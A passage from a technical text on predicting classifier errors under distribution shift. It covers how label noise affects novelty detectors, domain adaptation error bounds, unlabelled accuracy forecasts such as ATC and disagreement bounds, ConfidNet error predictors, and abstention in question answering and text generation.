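| Clothing1M, scraped | 38% | 0.660 | 0.763 | 0.910 |

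These figures are best cases and don't fall steadily as the labels get worse, so small differences between rows mean little. Across all detectors and classifiers, the median AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 5% when only 9% of the labels were wrong. Artificial mistakes spread evenly across the data generally did more damage than real ones at the same rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain that a network can learn where to be uncertain if the mistakes affect certain classes or kinds of image, whereas evenly spread mistakes lower its confidence on all familiar images.

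### Misclassified familiar images and unfamiliar ones

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also split the familiar test images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong, and measured how well each detector separated each group from the unfamiliar images. Softmax separated the wrongly classified images from the unfamiliar ones no better than guessing, with a median AUROC of about 0.5. Only four of the 20 detectors reached a median of 0.6, and all four use features from inside the network. None of the others exceeded 0.55.

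This explains much of the effect of wrong labels. If a is the network's accuracy on familiar images, the usual AUROC for novelty is a weighted average:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct images against unfamiliar) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong images against unfamiliar)

Suppose the two AUROCs on the right are 0.95 and 0.50. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the detector's overall AUROC is 0.93. If wrong labels cut the classifier's accuracy to 60%, the overall AUROC falls to 0.77, although the detector separates each group as well as before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that novelty detection tracked accuracy most closely for softmax, and they warn against assuming that a better classifier will fix the underlying weakness.

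Confusing misclassified familiar images with unfamiliar ones is a fault in a novelty detector but not in a failure detector. If the unfamiliar images belong to new classes, the network is wrong about both groups, so a failure detector can score them equally as long as both score below the correctly classified images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues question whether detectors should leave out misclassified familiar images.

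The weakness also appears in harder tests. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on half of the classes in a bird or aircraft dataset and used the other half as unfamiliar images. They added evenly spread label mistakes. All 20 detectors were poor at telling misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and more label noise pushed the AUROCs closer to 0.5.

### When asking for help resolves an error

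Whether it helps to ask a person depends on the cause of the error. A mentor, someone the system can consult, can identify a shirt that a digit classifier has never seen. But if the image is a shape between a 4 and a 9, the mentor will be wrong half the time, just like the classifier, so asking takes time without reducing errors.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested a related problem in active learning, where a system chooses which images a person should label for its training set. The pool it chose from contained 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The system started with 20 labelled clean digits and requested five labels at a time until it had 300. When it chose the images with the lowest feature density, the network reached 70% test accuracy with 240 labels. Accuracy peaked at about 50% when it chose those with the highest softmax entropy, because it used its requests on ambiguous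 digits. With only clean digits in the pool, both methods reached 90%, but density took 160 labels and entropy took 245.

This experiment measures how much an answer improves later predictions, but a deployed system may need help with the current image. A mentor can still help with an ambiguous image if they have other information. Ambiguity depends on what the observer can see, and Peterson and colleagues note that people make few errors on high-resolution photographs of clearly distinct categories. A mentor with a sharper picture may be able to identify an object that is too unclear to classify at 32 by 32 pixels, and one who can ask the writer may learn which digit was meant. If neither is possible, the system needs an action that is acceptable under either answer. A mentor can also correct a wrong training label, but a novelty alarm would not flag the mislabelled image.

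### Separating the two uncertainties in practice

A system could use this distinction to ask about unfamiliar inputs and seek a better view of ambiguous ones, but only if it could tell them apart reliably, which recent work gives reason to doubt. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2024) found that most detectors, including several designed to detect novelty, give similar scores to unfamiliar images and to familiar images that the network gets wrong. This fits the objection by Li and colleagues (2025) that neither kind of score measures novelty, and the finding in FD-Shifts that the dropout measures failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

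DDU's results depend heavily on the network, as they did on Dirty-MNIST, and on the data. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs, density reached only 0.59 with a ResNet-50 and 0.63 with a wider network, compared with about 0.5 for entropy. Errors in the density score also make the entropy score less reliable, because DDU treats entropy as a sign of ambiguity only when the density score indicates that the image is familiar.

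The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to tell apart when data are scarce. Suppose a training set contains six similar shapes, three labelled 4 and three labelled 9. The shapes may be ambiguous, or they may be distinguished by a small gap at the top that the network has not yet learned to use. In the second case, more examples would remove the error, but the network's entropy could be equally high in both. Asking several people to label the six images is a more direct test. If they agree, the network can still learn to distinguish the shapes, but if they split evenly, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help.

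## The domain adaptation bound from dataset distance to error

A designer may want to know how many errors to expect when a classifier moves to a new population of inputs. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves an upper limit on the error rate in the new population. One of its examples is a spam filter trained on current users' email and then given to a new user, who receives different email but mostly agrees with the others about what counts as spam. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation.

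### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers classifiers that choose between two labels. Let H be the family of classifiers that a training method can produce, such as all linear classifiers. Write ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) for the error rates of a classifier h on the old and new populations. Then for every h in H,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the inputs differ and requires no labels. The shared error λ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both populations:

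λ = min over g in H of [ε_old(g) + ε_new(g)]

The divergence depends on how often pairs of classifiers disagree. Write dis_old(g, g′) for the share of old inputs to which g and g′ give different labels, and dis_new(g, g′) for the share of new ones. Then

d = 2 · max over g, g′ in H of |dis_new(g, g′) − dis_old(g, g′)|

Half the divergence is 0 if every pair of classifiers in the family disagrees as often on new inputs as on old ones, and 1 if some pair always agrees on old inputs and never on new ones. A difference between the populations therefore affects the divergence only if it changes how often some pair disagrees. Ben-David and colleagues also give a bound with a distance that counts every difference, but that distance is usually larger and nobody can estimate it reliably from a finite sample.

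The proof compares h with the best shared classifier, g*. If h is wrong about a new input, either g* is wrong too or the two disagree, so

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_new(g*) + dis_new(h, g*)

By the definition of d, the two classifiers can't disagree much more often on new inputs than on old ones:

dis_new(h, g*) ≤ dis_old(h, g*) + ½ d

On old inputs, they disagree only where one of them is wrong:

dis_old(h, g*) ≤ ε_old(h) + ε_old(g*)

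The two error rates of g* add up to λ, so substituting each line into the one before gives the theorem. Suppose h is wrong on 5% of old inputs, g* is wrong on 2% of old and 3% of new inputs, and half the divergence is 0.10. Then h and g* disagree on at most 5% + 2% = 7% of old inputs, and therefore on at most 7% + 10% = 17% of new ones. Since g* is wrong on 3% of new inputs, h is wrong on at most 17% + 3% = 20% of them.

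### Two shifts with the same bound and opposite results

The theorem can give the same error bound for a harmless shift and a disastrous one. For example, a hypothetical classifier tells round road signs from triangular ones. Its training photographs were all taken by day, and the new ones were all taken at night. The family H contains every linear classifier that uses two features, shape and brightness. The trained classifier uses only shape, so it makes no errors by day or at night.

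We can find the divergence by comparing a classifier that always answers "round" with one that answers "round" for bright photographs and "triangular" for dark ones. They agree on every daytime photograph and disagree on every night-time one, so half the divergence is 1. The upper limit on the error rate is therefore 100%, which no classifier can exceed anyway, although the actual error rate is 0.

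In the other example, a robot puts steel parts in the left bin and plastic parts in the right one. Then someone swaps the bins. The parts look the same, so every pair of classifiers disagrees as often as before and the divergence is 0. But every correct answer is reversed. A classifier that was wrong on a share e of the parts before the swap is wrong on a share 1 − e after it, so any classifier's two errors add up to 1, and λ is 1.

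| | Signs at night | Swapped bins |
|---|---|---|
| Error on old inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 1 | 0 |
| Shared error λ | 0 | 1 |
| Upper limit on new error | 1 | 1 |
| Actual new error | 0 | 1 |

A novelty detector that responds to brightness would raise a false alarm for every night-time sign. Any detector that takes only the parts as input would miss the swapped bins.

The result for the road signs depends on the family of classifiers, H. If H contained only classifiers that use shape, and round signs were as common by night as by day, the divergence would be 0 and the theorem would guarantee an error rate of 0. This is a reason to train a network to ignore differences between old and new inputs. But those differences may carry information about the right label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that making the inputs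 look alike can't produce a low error rate if no single classifier does well on both old and new inputs.

### Why the bound makes a poor failure alarm

A large divergence removes the guarantee but doesn't imply that the classifier will fail. To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues label every old input 0 and every new input 1, then train a second classifier from the same family to tell them apart. If it mislabels 5% of the old inputs and 5% of the new ones, half the divergence is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90. This second classifier is a novelty detector, so whenever the family contains a good novelty detector, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about error.

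Computing the shared error, λ, is a further obstacle because it requires correct labels for the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that with enough of those labels, there would be no need to adapt an old classifier. In their experiment on product reviews, they assume that λ is negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. That is plausible for reviews, but in the example of the swapped bins, the same assumption would leave out the error caused by the swap.

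The experiment also shows that distance can be informative when λ is small. Classifiers that labeled clothing reviews as positive or negative made more errors when they were trained on reviews of more distant product types. But the distance was useless as a numerical forecast of the error rate, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term to the limit:

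4 · √{[2V · log(2m) + log(2/δ)] / m}

Here m is the number of inputs sampled from each population, V (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. A linear classifier with the study's 1,600 word features has V = 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each population and δ = 0.05, the extra term is almost 10, though no error rate can exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues leave this term out of their calculations.

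Even a tight limit would apply to the overall error rate, not to the chance of error on a particular input. Suppose 99% of new inputs follow the old distribution and the other 1% are of a kind the classifier always gets wrong. Half the divergence is then at most 0.01. If λ is also small, the theorem guarantees that the overall error rate hardly rises, even though the classifier fails on every one of the rare inputs.

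### What no method can learn from unlabelled inputs

A better theorem could not remove these gaps without further assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers any method that receives labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones. Earlier work had shown that a small divergence and a small λ together are enough for successful learning. The paper proves that assuming the same labelling rule for both populations can't replace either condition.

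The paper's main example uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, are the old population, and the even-numbered points, all labelled 1, are the new one. The classifiers are thresholds, which label everything to the left of some position 1 and everything to the right 0. Two thresholds disagree exactly on the points between them, which include almost equal numbers of odd and even points. Half the divergence is therefore 1/6 with six points of each kind and 1/1,000 with a thousand. But a threshold that labels most even points correctly must also mislabel most odd ones, so λ is 5/6 with six points of each kind and 0.999 with a thousand.

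A single rule (odd points are labeled 0, even points 1) covers both populations, so this counts as covariate shift. The condition is weak here because no point occurs in both populations, so the old labels don't restrict the new ones. The same is likely true of images, since two photographs are almost never identical.

Now suppose the even points are either all labelled 1 or all labelled 0. The old labels and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so a learning method can't distinguish them. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues used this argument to prove that, for any method and any amount of data, there is some labelling for which the error rate has at least a 50% chance of being 50% or more. The argument also applies to a monitor. If a fixed classifier answers 0 for every even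 point, it is always wrong on those points in the first case and always right in the second, but the monitor receives the same data in both.

A small λ doesn't guarantee low error either if the divergence is large. Two possible cases may each have a different good shared classifier, and the learner can't tell from the data which one to use. A common response to a shift is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that this can help or hurt.

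Suppose old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. All new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, so half the divergence is 0.9. The best threshold for the old data is 0.7, so ordinary training produces a classifier that answers 0 for every new input. Its error rate on the new inputs is 100% if their labels are 1 and 0% if their labels are 0. Reweighting reverses these error rates. The new inputs are equally unfamiliar in both cases, and λ is small in both (0.2 and 0.1, respectively).

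Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the amount of data needed for adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under the stronger assumptions that the two populations are closely related and a simple classifier is perfect on the new one. They also describe settings in which most of that data can be unlabelled, which makes it easier to collect.

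Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a matching result about measuring accuracy in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If nothing is known about the classifier in advance, its accuracy on new inputs can be determined only when the assumptions about the shift fix the probability of each label for every new input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

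An invented medical example shows how two reasonable assumptions can lead to different forecasts. In the old population, half the patients are ill. Of the ill patients, 90% cough, as do 30% of the healthy ones, and the classifier diagnoses illness whenever a patient coughs. It is wrong for 25% of the patients who cough and 12.5% of those who don't, or 20% overall. In the new population, the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 84%.

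Coughs may have become more common but remained as strong a sign of illness as before. The error rate is then 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5% = 23%. Alternatively, the illness may have spread to 90% of patients and still cause coughs as often as before, which also produces 84% with a cough. The classifier is then wrong for the 10% of ill patients without a cough and the 30% of healthy patients with one, so the error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. The new patients' coughs alone therefore can't show whether the classifier has become worse or better.

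### Forecasts from distance and from confidence

Researchers have nevertheless tried to forecast accuracy on unlabelled data, assuming that real shifts follow regular patterns. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could forecast accuracy from the distance between datasets, using 12 types of network trained on ImageNet. For each measure of distance, they fitted a straight line relating distance to the loss of accuracy on artificially altered images, for which they had labels. They then used the line to forecast the loss on six natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and other renditions.

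They compared the distances with two measures based on softmax confidence. Average confidence uses the mean confidence on the new images as the forecast of accuracy. The difference of confidences is the drop in mean confidence from old to new images. For example, suppose a network has an accuracy of 80% and a mean confidence of 85% on old images, and its mean confidence falls to 70% on new ones. Average confidence gives a forecast of 70%. The difference of confidences is 15 points, and subtracting it from the old accuracy gives a forecast of 65%, which corrects for the network's overconfidence on the old images. The fitted version uses a line learned from the altered images to convert the drop in confidence into a loss of accuracy.

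| Basis of the forecast | Average error on natural shifts |
|---|---|
| No loss of accuracy | 23 points |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (a distance between features) | 10 points |
| Average confidence | 9.2 points |
| Difference of confidences, without fitting | 7.2 points |
| Difference of confidences, fitted | 5.0 points |

The distances most like the divergence in the theorem come from training a classifier to separate old images from new ones. They did not predict lost accuracy significantly better than assuming no loss. Maximum mean discrepancy did about as well as average confidence, which doesn't require labeled altered images. Distance doesn't measure which changes affect the network's answers, so its relationship to lost accuracy can differ from one kind of shift to another.

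Distance was a much better predictor of accuracy when the test shifts were also artificial. Predictions from the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of the features, were off by an average of 3.9 points on these shifts, the same as predictions from the difference of confidences. A designer who knows what kind of shift to expect and has labelled examples of it could therefore use distance to predict accuracy.

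The fitted confidence method also needs labelled examples, and it assumes that a given drop in confidence means the same loss of accuracy under a new shift. This assumption fails badly on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. The networks lost an average of 87 points of accuracy on it, and the forecasts of that loss were wrong by 39 points on average, or 29 points when Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on natural shifts instead.

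### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs no labelled examples of any shift. It uses labelled old images to set a confidence threshold so that the share of those images below it equals the classifier's error rate on them. The forecast error rate for a new population is the share of new images below the same threshold. If a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 old images, the threshold lies just above the 100th lowest score. If 250 of 1,000 new images fall below it, the forecast error rate is 25%. The forecast can be correct even if these are not the images the classifier gets wrong, because only the totals have to match.

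The table gives each forecast's average error in percentage points, for one type of network whose confidence Garg and colleagues first calibrated on old images. They used the difference of confidences without fitting. The disagreement column uses the share of new images that two separately trained networks label differently, and ATC uses entropy instead of the top probability.

| Training data and shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
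|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, new photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, familiar sub-classes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, unseen sub-classes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen sub-classes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but all four methods were much less accurate on unseen sub-classes. Fitting a line to the difference of confidences on familiar sub-classes, as Guillory and colleagues would, roughly halved that method's error on the unseen sub-classes of Living-17, but ATC was still more accurate.

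ATC assumes that the number of low-confidence images rises and falls with the number of errors. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, provided that only the link between the misleading feature and the label changes. If the reliable feature also loses its most extreme values, ATC can overestimate accuracy. It would also miss the swapped bins, because the swap would not change the classifier's confidence.

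### A bound from disagreement

For a safety decision, the average error of a forecast may matter less than whether it is too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, returned to the idea of an upper limit and made it tighter. The 2010 theorem considers every pair of classifiers, but a designer cares only about the one in use. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore keep that classifier h fixed and train one opponent, called a critic, to agree with h on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. If c is the critic, their limit is

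ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + dis_new(h, c) − dis_old(h, c) + a margin for sampling error

The critic represents a simple labelling rule that fits the old data but would give h the highest possible error on the new data. The limit holds if h's error rises no more under the true labels than under the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is usually true because real labelling rules are simple and nobody chose them to maximise h's error.

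For the road signs, if both shapes are equally common, a linear critic that matches the classifier on every daytime photograph can contradict it on only half of the night-time ones. The limit is then 50%, compared with 100% from the original theorem. For the swapped bins, the old and new parts look the same, so the critic disagrees with h equally often on both. The limit is therefore 0, apart from the sampling margin, while the actual error rate is 100%. The original theorem remains correct here because it includes λ, which nobody can compute without new labels. The newer limit can be computed without them, but it depends on an assumption that the swap violates.

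Rosenfeld and Garg tested the limit on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The table gives the average error of each forecast and how often the true error rate was at or below the forecast. The first two columns of figures are for networks trained without domain-adversarial training, a method that makes old and new inputs hard to tell apart in feature space, and the last column is for networks trained with it.

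| Method | Average error | True error within forecast | The same, with domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Disagreement limit | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Disagreement limit, no sampling margin | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

ATC came closer on average, but it overestimated accuracy for 70% of the shifts, and these overestimates tended to grow as the true accuracy fell. The disagreement limit was almost never too optimistic for ordinary networks, but it often overstated the error.

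The "almost" in the paper's title matters because the assumption about the critic is equivalent to the limit itself, apart from the sampling margin, so the evidence for the assumption is that it has held on past datasets. Unlike the unstated assumptions behind other methods, it is simple enough that we can anticipate some of its failures. One such case is domain-adversarial training, which hides the difference between old and new inputs. A critic that disagrees with h mainly on new inputs can also be used to identify them, so hiding that difference weakens the critic too. The true labels may still disagree with the network's answers, but the critic can no longer represent that disagreement.

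The sampling margin also makes the method unsuitable for small samples. With plenty of old data and a 1% chance that the limit fails, the margin adds about 18 percentage points to the limit for 68 new images, the size of the smallest test sets in the study. For a single new image, the margin exceeds 100 points, so warning about individual inputs requires a different kind of predictor.

Labelling a random sample of new inputs lets us estimate accuracy without assumptions about the shift. With 100 correctly labelled images, the estimate is off by no more than 4 points on average, whereas ATC's estimates were off by 11 to 18 points on unseen sub-classes. Garg and colleagues consider fresh labels too slow and expensive for many uses, especially when the population keeps changing. But a hospital that installs a new scanner and keeps it for years could reasonably ask a radiologist to label 100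 scans before relying on a forecast of accuracy.

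## Models trained to predict another model's mistakes

A hundred labelled scans can give an overall error rate, but a monitor needs a forecast for each scan. Labelled examples also show which inputs a model gets wrong, so an engineer can use those results to train a second model that estimates how likely the first model's output is to be wrong. This error predictor takes either the input itself or the numbers that the first model computed from it. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) describes ConfidNet, an error predictor for image classifiers.

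### True class probability

Softmax confidence is the highest of the class probabilities, so it can be high even when the answer is wrong. Corbière and colleagues train ConfidNet to estimate a different number, the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer y*:

true class probability = p(y* | x)

The true class probability equals the softmax confidence when the classifier is right and is lower when the classifier is wrong. The table shows four invented images and a classifier with three classes.

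| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Right answer | Classifier | Softmax confidence | True class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Cat | Right | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Dog | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Cat | Right | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 | Dog | Wrong | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Softmax confidence ranks the wrong answer on image B above both right answers, while true class probability puts it last. True class probability still ranks the wrong answer on D above the right answer on C, so it doesn't separate right and wrong answers perfectly.

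Such overlaps can occur only when the classifier assigns the true class a probability between 1/K and 1/2, where K is the number of classes. If the probability is above 1/2, the classifier must be right because the other classes share less than 1/2. If it is below 1/K, some other class must have a higher probability, so the classifier must be wrong. The range is wide when there are many classes, but Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because modern networks are overconfident.

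Dividing the true class probability by the softmax confidence removes the overlap, because every right answer scores exactly 1 and every wrong answer scores less (0.87 for image D). But this ratio may be harder to learn, because all right answers have the same target, even those the classifier only narrowly got right.

### Training the second network

Nobody knows the right answer when the classifier is in use, so ConfidNet has to estimate the true class probability from the image. Corbière and colleagues first train the classifier as usual and freeze it. They run the labelled training images through it and record the probability it gives to each right answer. They then attach five new layers to the classifier's features, ending in a single output ĉ(x) between 0 and 1, and train these layers to minimise the average squared difference:

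loss = (1/N) Σᵢ [ĉ(xᵢ) − p(yᵢ* | xᵢ)]²

The last step in training ConfidNet is to copy the classifier's feature-producing layers and adjust the copy to improve the confidence estimate. The classifier still uses the original layers, so its accuracy doesn't change. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on ConfidNet, reports that adding layers to the network that estimates confidence made no difference.

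Corbière and colleagues mainly report the area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive cases. The table gives this area as a percentage, and higher is better. The dropout column uses the entropy of the class probabilities averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs.

| Images | Softmax | Dropout entropy | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.1 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
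| SVHN | 48.2 | 43.9 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| CamVid street scenes, by pixel | 48.5 | 49.4 | 50.5 |

ConfidNet had the best result on every dataset, but its advantage in AUROC was small. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.921 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.915 for softmax, and 0.863 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.857. Trust Score, another method tested, compares an image's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. It did well on handwritten digits but did worst on both CIFAR datasets.

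### Too few errors to learn from

An accurate classifier makes few mistakes for an error predictor to learn from. The ResNet that Guérin and colleagues studied mislabelled only 127 of its 50,000 training images, so a predictor that always forecast a correct label would be right for 99.7% of them.

True class probability helps because it also distinguishes between right answers. A classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.55 came closer to an error than one that gives it 0.99, but a right-or-wrong label treats them alike. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on right-or-wrong labels instead, its score fell from 49.9 to 48.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 50.5 to 49.0 on CamVid. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) also reports that the finer information improves failure detection when very few errors are available.

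An engineer can also train the predictor on images that were not used to train the classifier. Corbière and colleagues tried this with a tenth of the data. The score rose slightly on CIFAR-100, from 73.7 to 73.9, but on MNIST it fell from 57 to 33 for one network and from 44 to 34 for another.

The difference probably comes from how many errors the classifiers made on the held-out images. The CIFAR-100 classifier labelled 95.6% of its training images correctly but only 66.0% of the held-out ones. It made about 1,700 errors on the 5,000 held-out images, nearly as many as the roughly 2,000 it made on the other 45,000. The MNIST networks were more than 97% accurate on both sets, so they made few errors on the held-out tenth of the data. Holding out more images would provide more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

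Cross-validation avoids this trade-off. The engineer trains several copies of the classifier, leaving a different part of the data out of each, and collects each copy's errors on the part it has not seen. Every image is then used as a test, although a copy trained on less data may make different errors from the final classifier. Corbière and colleagues also suggest creating errors artificially, for example with adversarial attacks.

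### A better ranking with more undetected errors

In FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet with softmax confidence averaged over 50 dropout runs. The dropout average did better on familiar images, with an AURC (times 1,000, lower is better) of 67.0 against ConfidNet's 72.7 on CIFAR-100, and 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10. But ConfidNet did better on both datasets when they scored only the ranking of errors, as it had in the original ConfidNet paper.

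Both results can be true because averaging over dropout also made the classifier more accurate. The AUGRC formula shows how much this mattered, since its first term depends on the ranking and its second only on the number of errors. The table gives both terms for CIFAR-100, calculated from the published accuracies and AUROCs and also multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC | Ranking part | Error-count part |
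|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, network trained with dropout | 73.3% | 0.873 | 77.4 | 24.9 | 35.6 |
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 0.889 | 72.7 | 21.7 | 35.6 |
| Softmax, network trained without dropout | 75.1% | 0.874 | 70.2 | 23.6 | 31.0 |
| Softmax, averaged over dropout | 75.5% | 0.875 | 67.0 | 23.1 | 30.0 |

ConfidNet clearly beats softmax when the classifier's accuracy is the same. Compared with the dropout average, it gains 1.4 points from better ranking but loses 5.6 from additional errors. ConfidNet could therefore help a designer who must keep a given classifier, but a designer who can change the classifier may do better by making it more accurate. Softmax from the network trained without dropout also beat ConfidNet, and it needs only one run per image, compared with 50 for the dropout average.

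ConfidNet did well earlier partly because Corbière and colleagues compared it with dropout entropy, which had an AURC of 72.4 on CIFAR-100 in FD-Shifts, about the same as ConfidNet's. The dropout score that won averages the top class probability instead, which works better.

ConfidNet's results also varied widely between datasets. On the tissue images in CAMELYON-17, its AURC was 5.0, compared with 10.1 for plain softmax and 6.9 for the dropout average. On the animal photographs in iWildCam, its AURC was 143, compared with 62 for plain softmax, although the classifiers were about equally accurate. A lower AURC is better, so a trained predictor won't necessarily improve on softmax, even on familiar images.

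### When a question-answering model should abstain

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) applied error prediction to a language model that answers questions by selecting a phrase from a passage. They trained the model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Users often ask questions unlike the training data, so each test mixed equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, 40% to 48% of the questions in four of the other datasets, and 18% in the fifth.

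Kamath and colleagues call their error predictor a calibrator. It is a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the chosen answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the question-answering model had not seen and 1,600 questions from one unfamiliar dataset. They then tested it with a different unfamiliar dataset and averaged the results over all 20 possible pairs.

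The table gives the share of questions that the system can answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers correct.

| Score used for abstaining | 80% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of errors | 74.9% | 66.6% |

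The novelty detector and the best calibrator use the same type of model, the same inputs and the same mixture of training data. The detector learns to predict whether a question comes from SQuAD, while the calibrator learns to predict whether the question-answering model answers it correctly. Training for correctness instead raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 18 percentage points through this change alone.

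A better novelty detector could not have closed the gap. With a detector that separated the datasets perfectly, the system could answer every SQuAD question and about 1% more at 80% accuracy, for a coverage of roughly 51%. The system could not reach 90% accuracy by accepting only familiar questions, because the model gets just 81% of those right.

Softmax confidence did poorly on the mixture because the same value corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions, so no single threshold suited both. When all the questions were familiar or all were unfamiliar, the calibrator had almost no advantage over softmax.

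The calibrator makes some use of novelty. Removing passage length from its inputs reduced coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Kamath and colleagues explain that longer passages contain more possible answers, and that passage length differs greatly between datasets. Length can therefore indicate which dataset a question comes from, but the calibrator uses this only as far as it helps predict mistakes.

Averaging softmax confidence over 30 dropout runs gave 57.5% coverage without a calibrator, slightly more than the calibrator achieved on its own. Giving the calibrator the dropout results as inputs raised coverage to 60.0%. Combining the two methods can therefore help, although the calibrator adds less to the averaged confidence than to ordinary softmax confidence.

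Training the question-answering model itself on labelled questions from an unfamiliar dataset, with softmax confidence as the monitor, gave a coverage of 51.8%, less than the calibrator. When the labelled questions came from the same dataset as the test, training the model on them gave higher coverage than the calibrator. An engineer who can collect examples of the expected questions is therefore better off training the model on them first.

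### Perplexity and novelty in generated text

A summary or translation can be partly good, so a monitor for generated text has to rank outputs by quality. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared novelty scores with perplexity, which is the counterpart of softmax confidence for text:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) ]

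Here x is the source text and y₁ to y_T are the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model generates. Perplexity is low when the model gives each token a high probability.

To measure novelty, Ren and colleagues averaged the features of each text and computed the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the training texts. They then subtracted its distance to a broad collection of general texts. A positive score means the text is closer to the general collection than to the training texts. They computed this score for both inputs and outputs.

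They tested a summarising model trained on BBC articles. People rated its summaries of BBC articles, other news, Reddit stories and chat dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5. For a translation model, they used an automatic measure of quality. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and quality, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

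| Score | Summaries: familiar | Summaries: mixed | Translations: familiar | Translations: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Novelty of the input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Novelty of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Fitted combination of all three | 0.235 | 0.422 | 0.318 | 0.352 |

On familiar articles, novelty was almost useless for predicting which summaries were good. It became useful when the articles were mixed with chats and Reddit stories, probably because the model summarised those much worse than news. Perplexity was instead weak on unfamiliar text. Its correlation with quality was only 0.068 on one set of chat dialogues. By this measure, other news was also slightly more familiar than BBC articles, although the model sometimes summarised CNN articles with nothing but a copyright notice.

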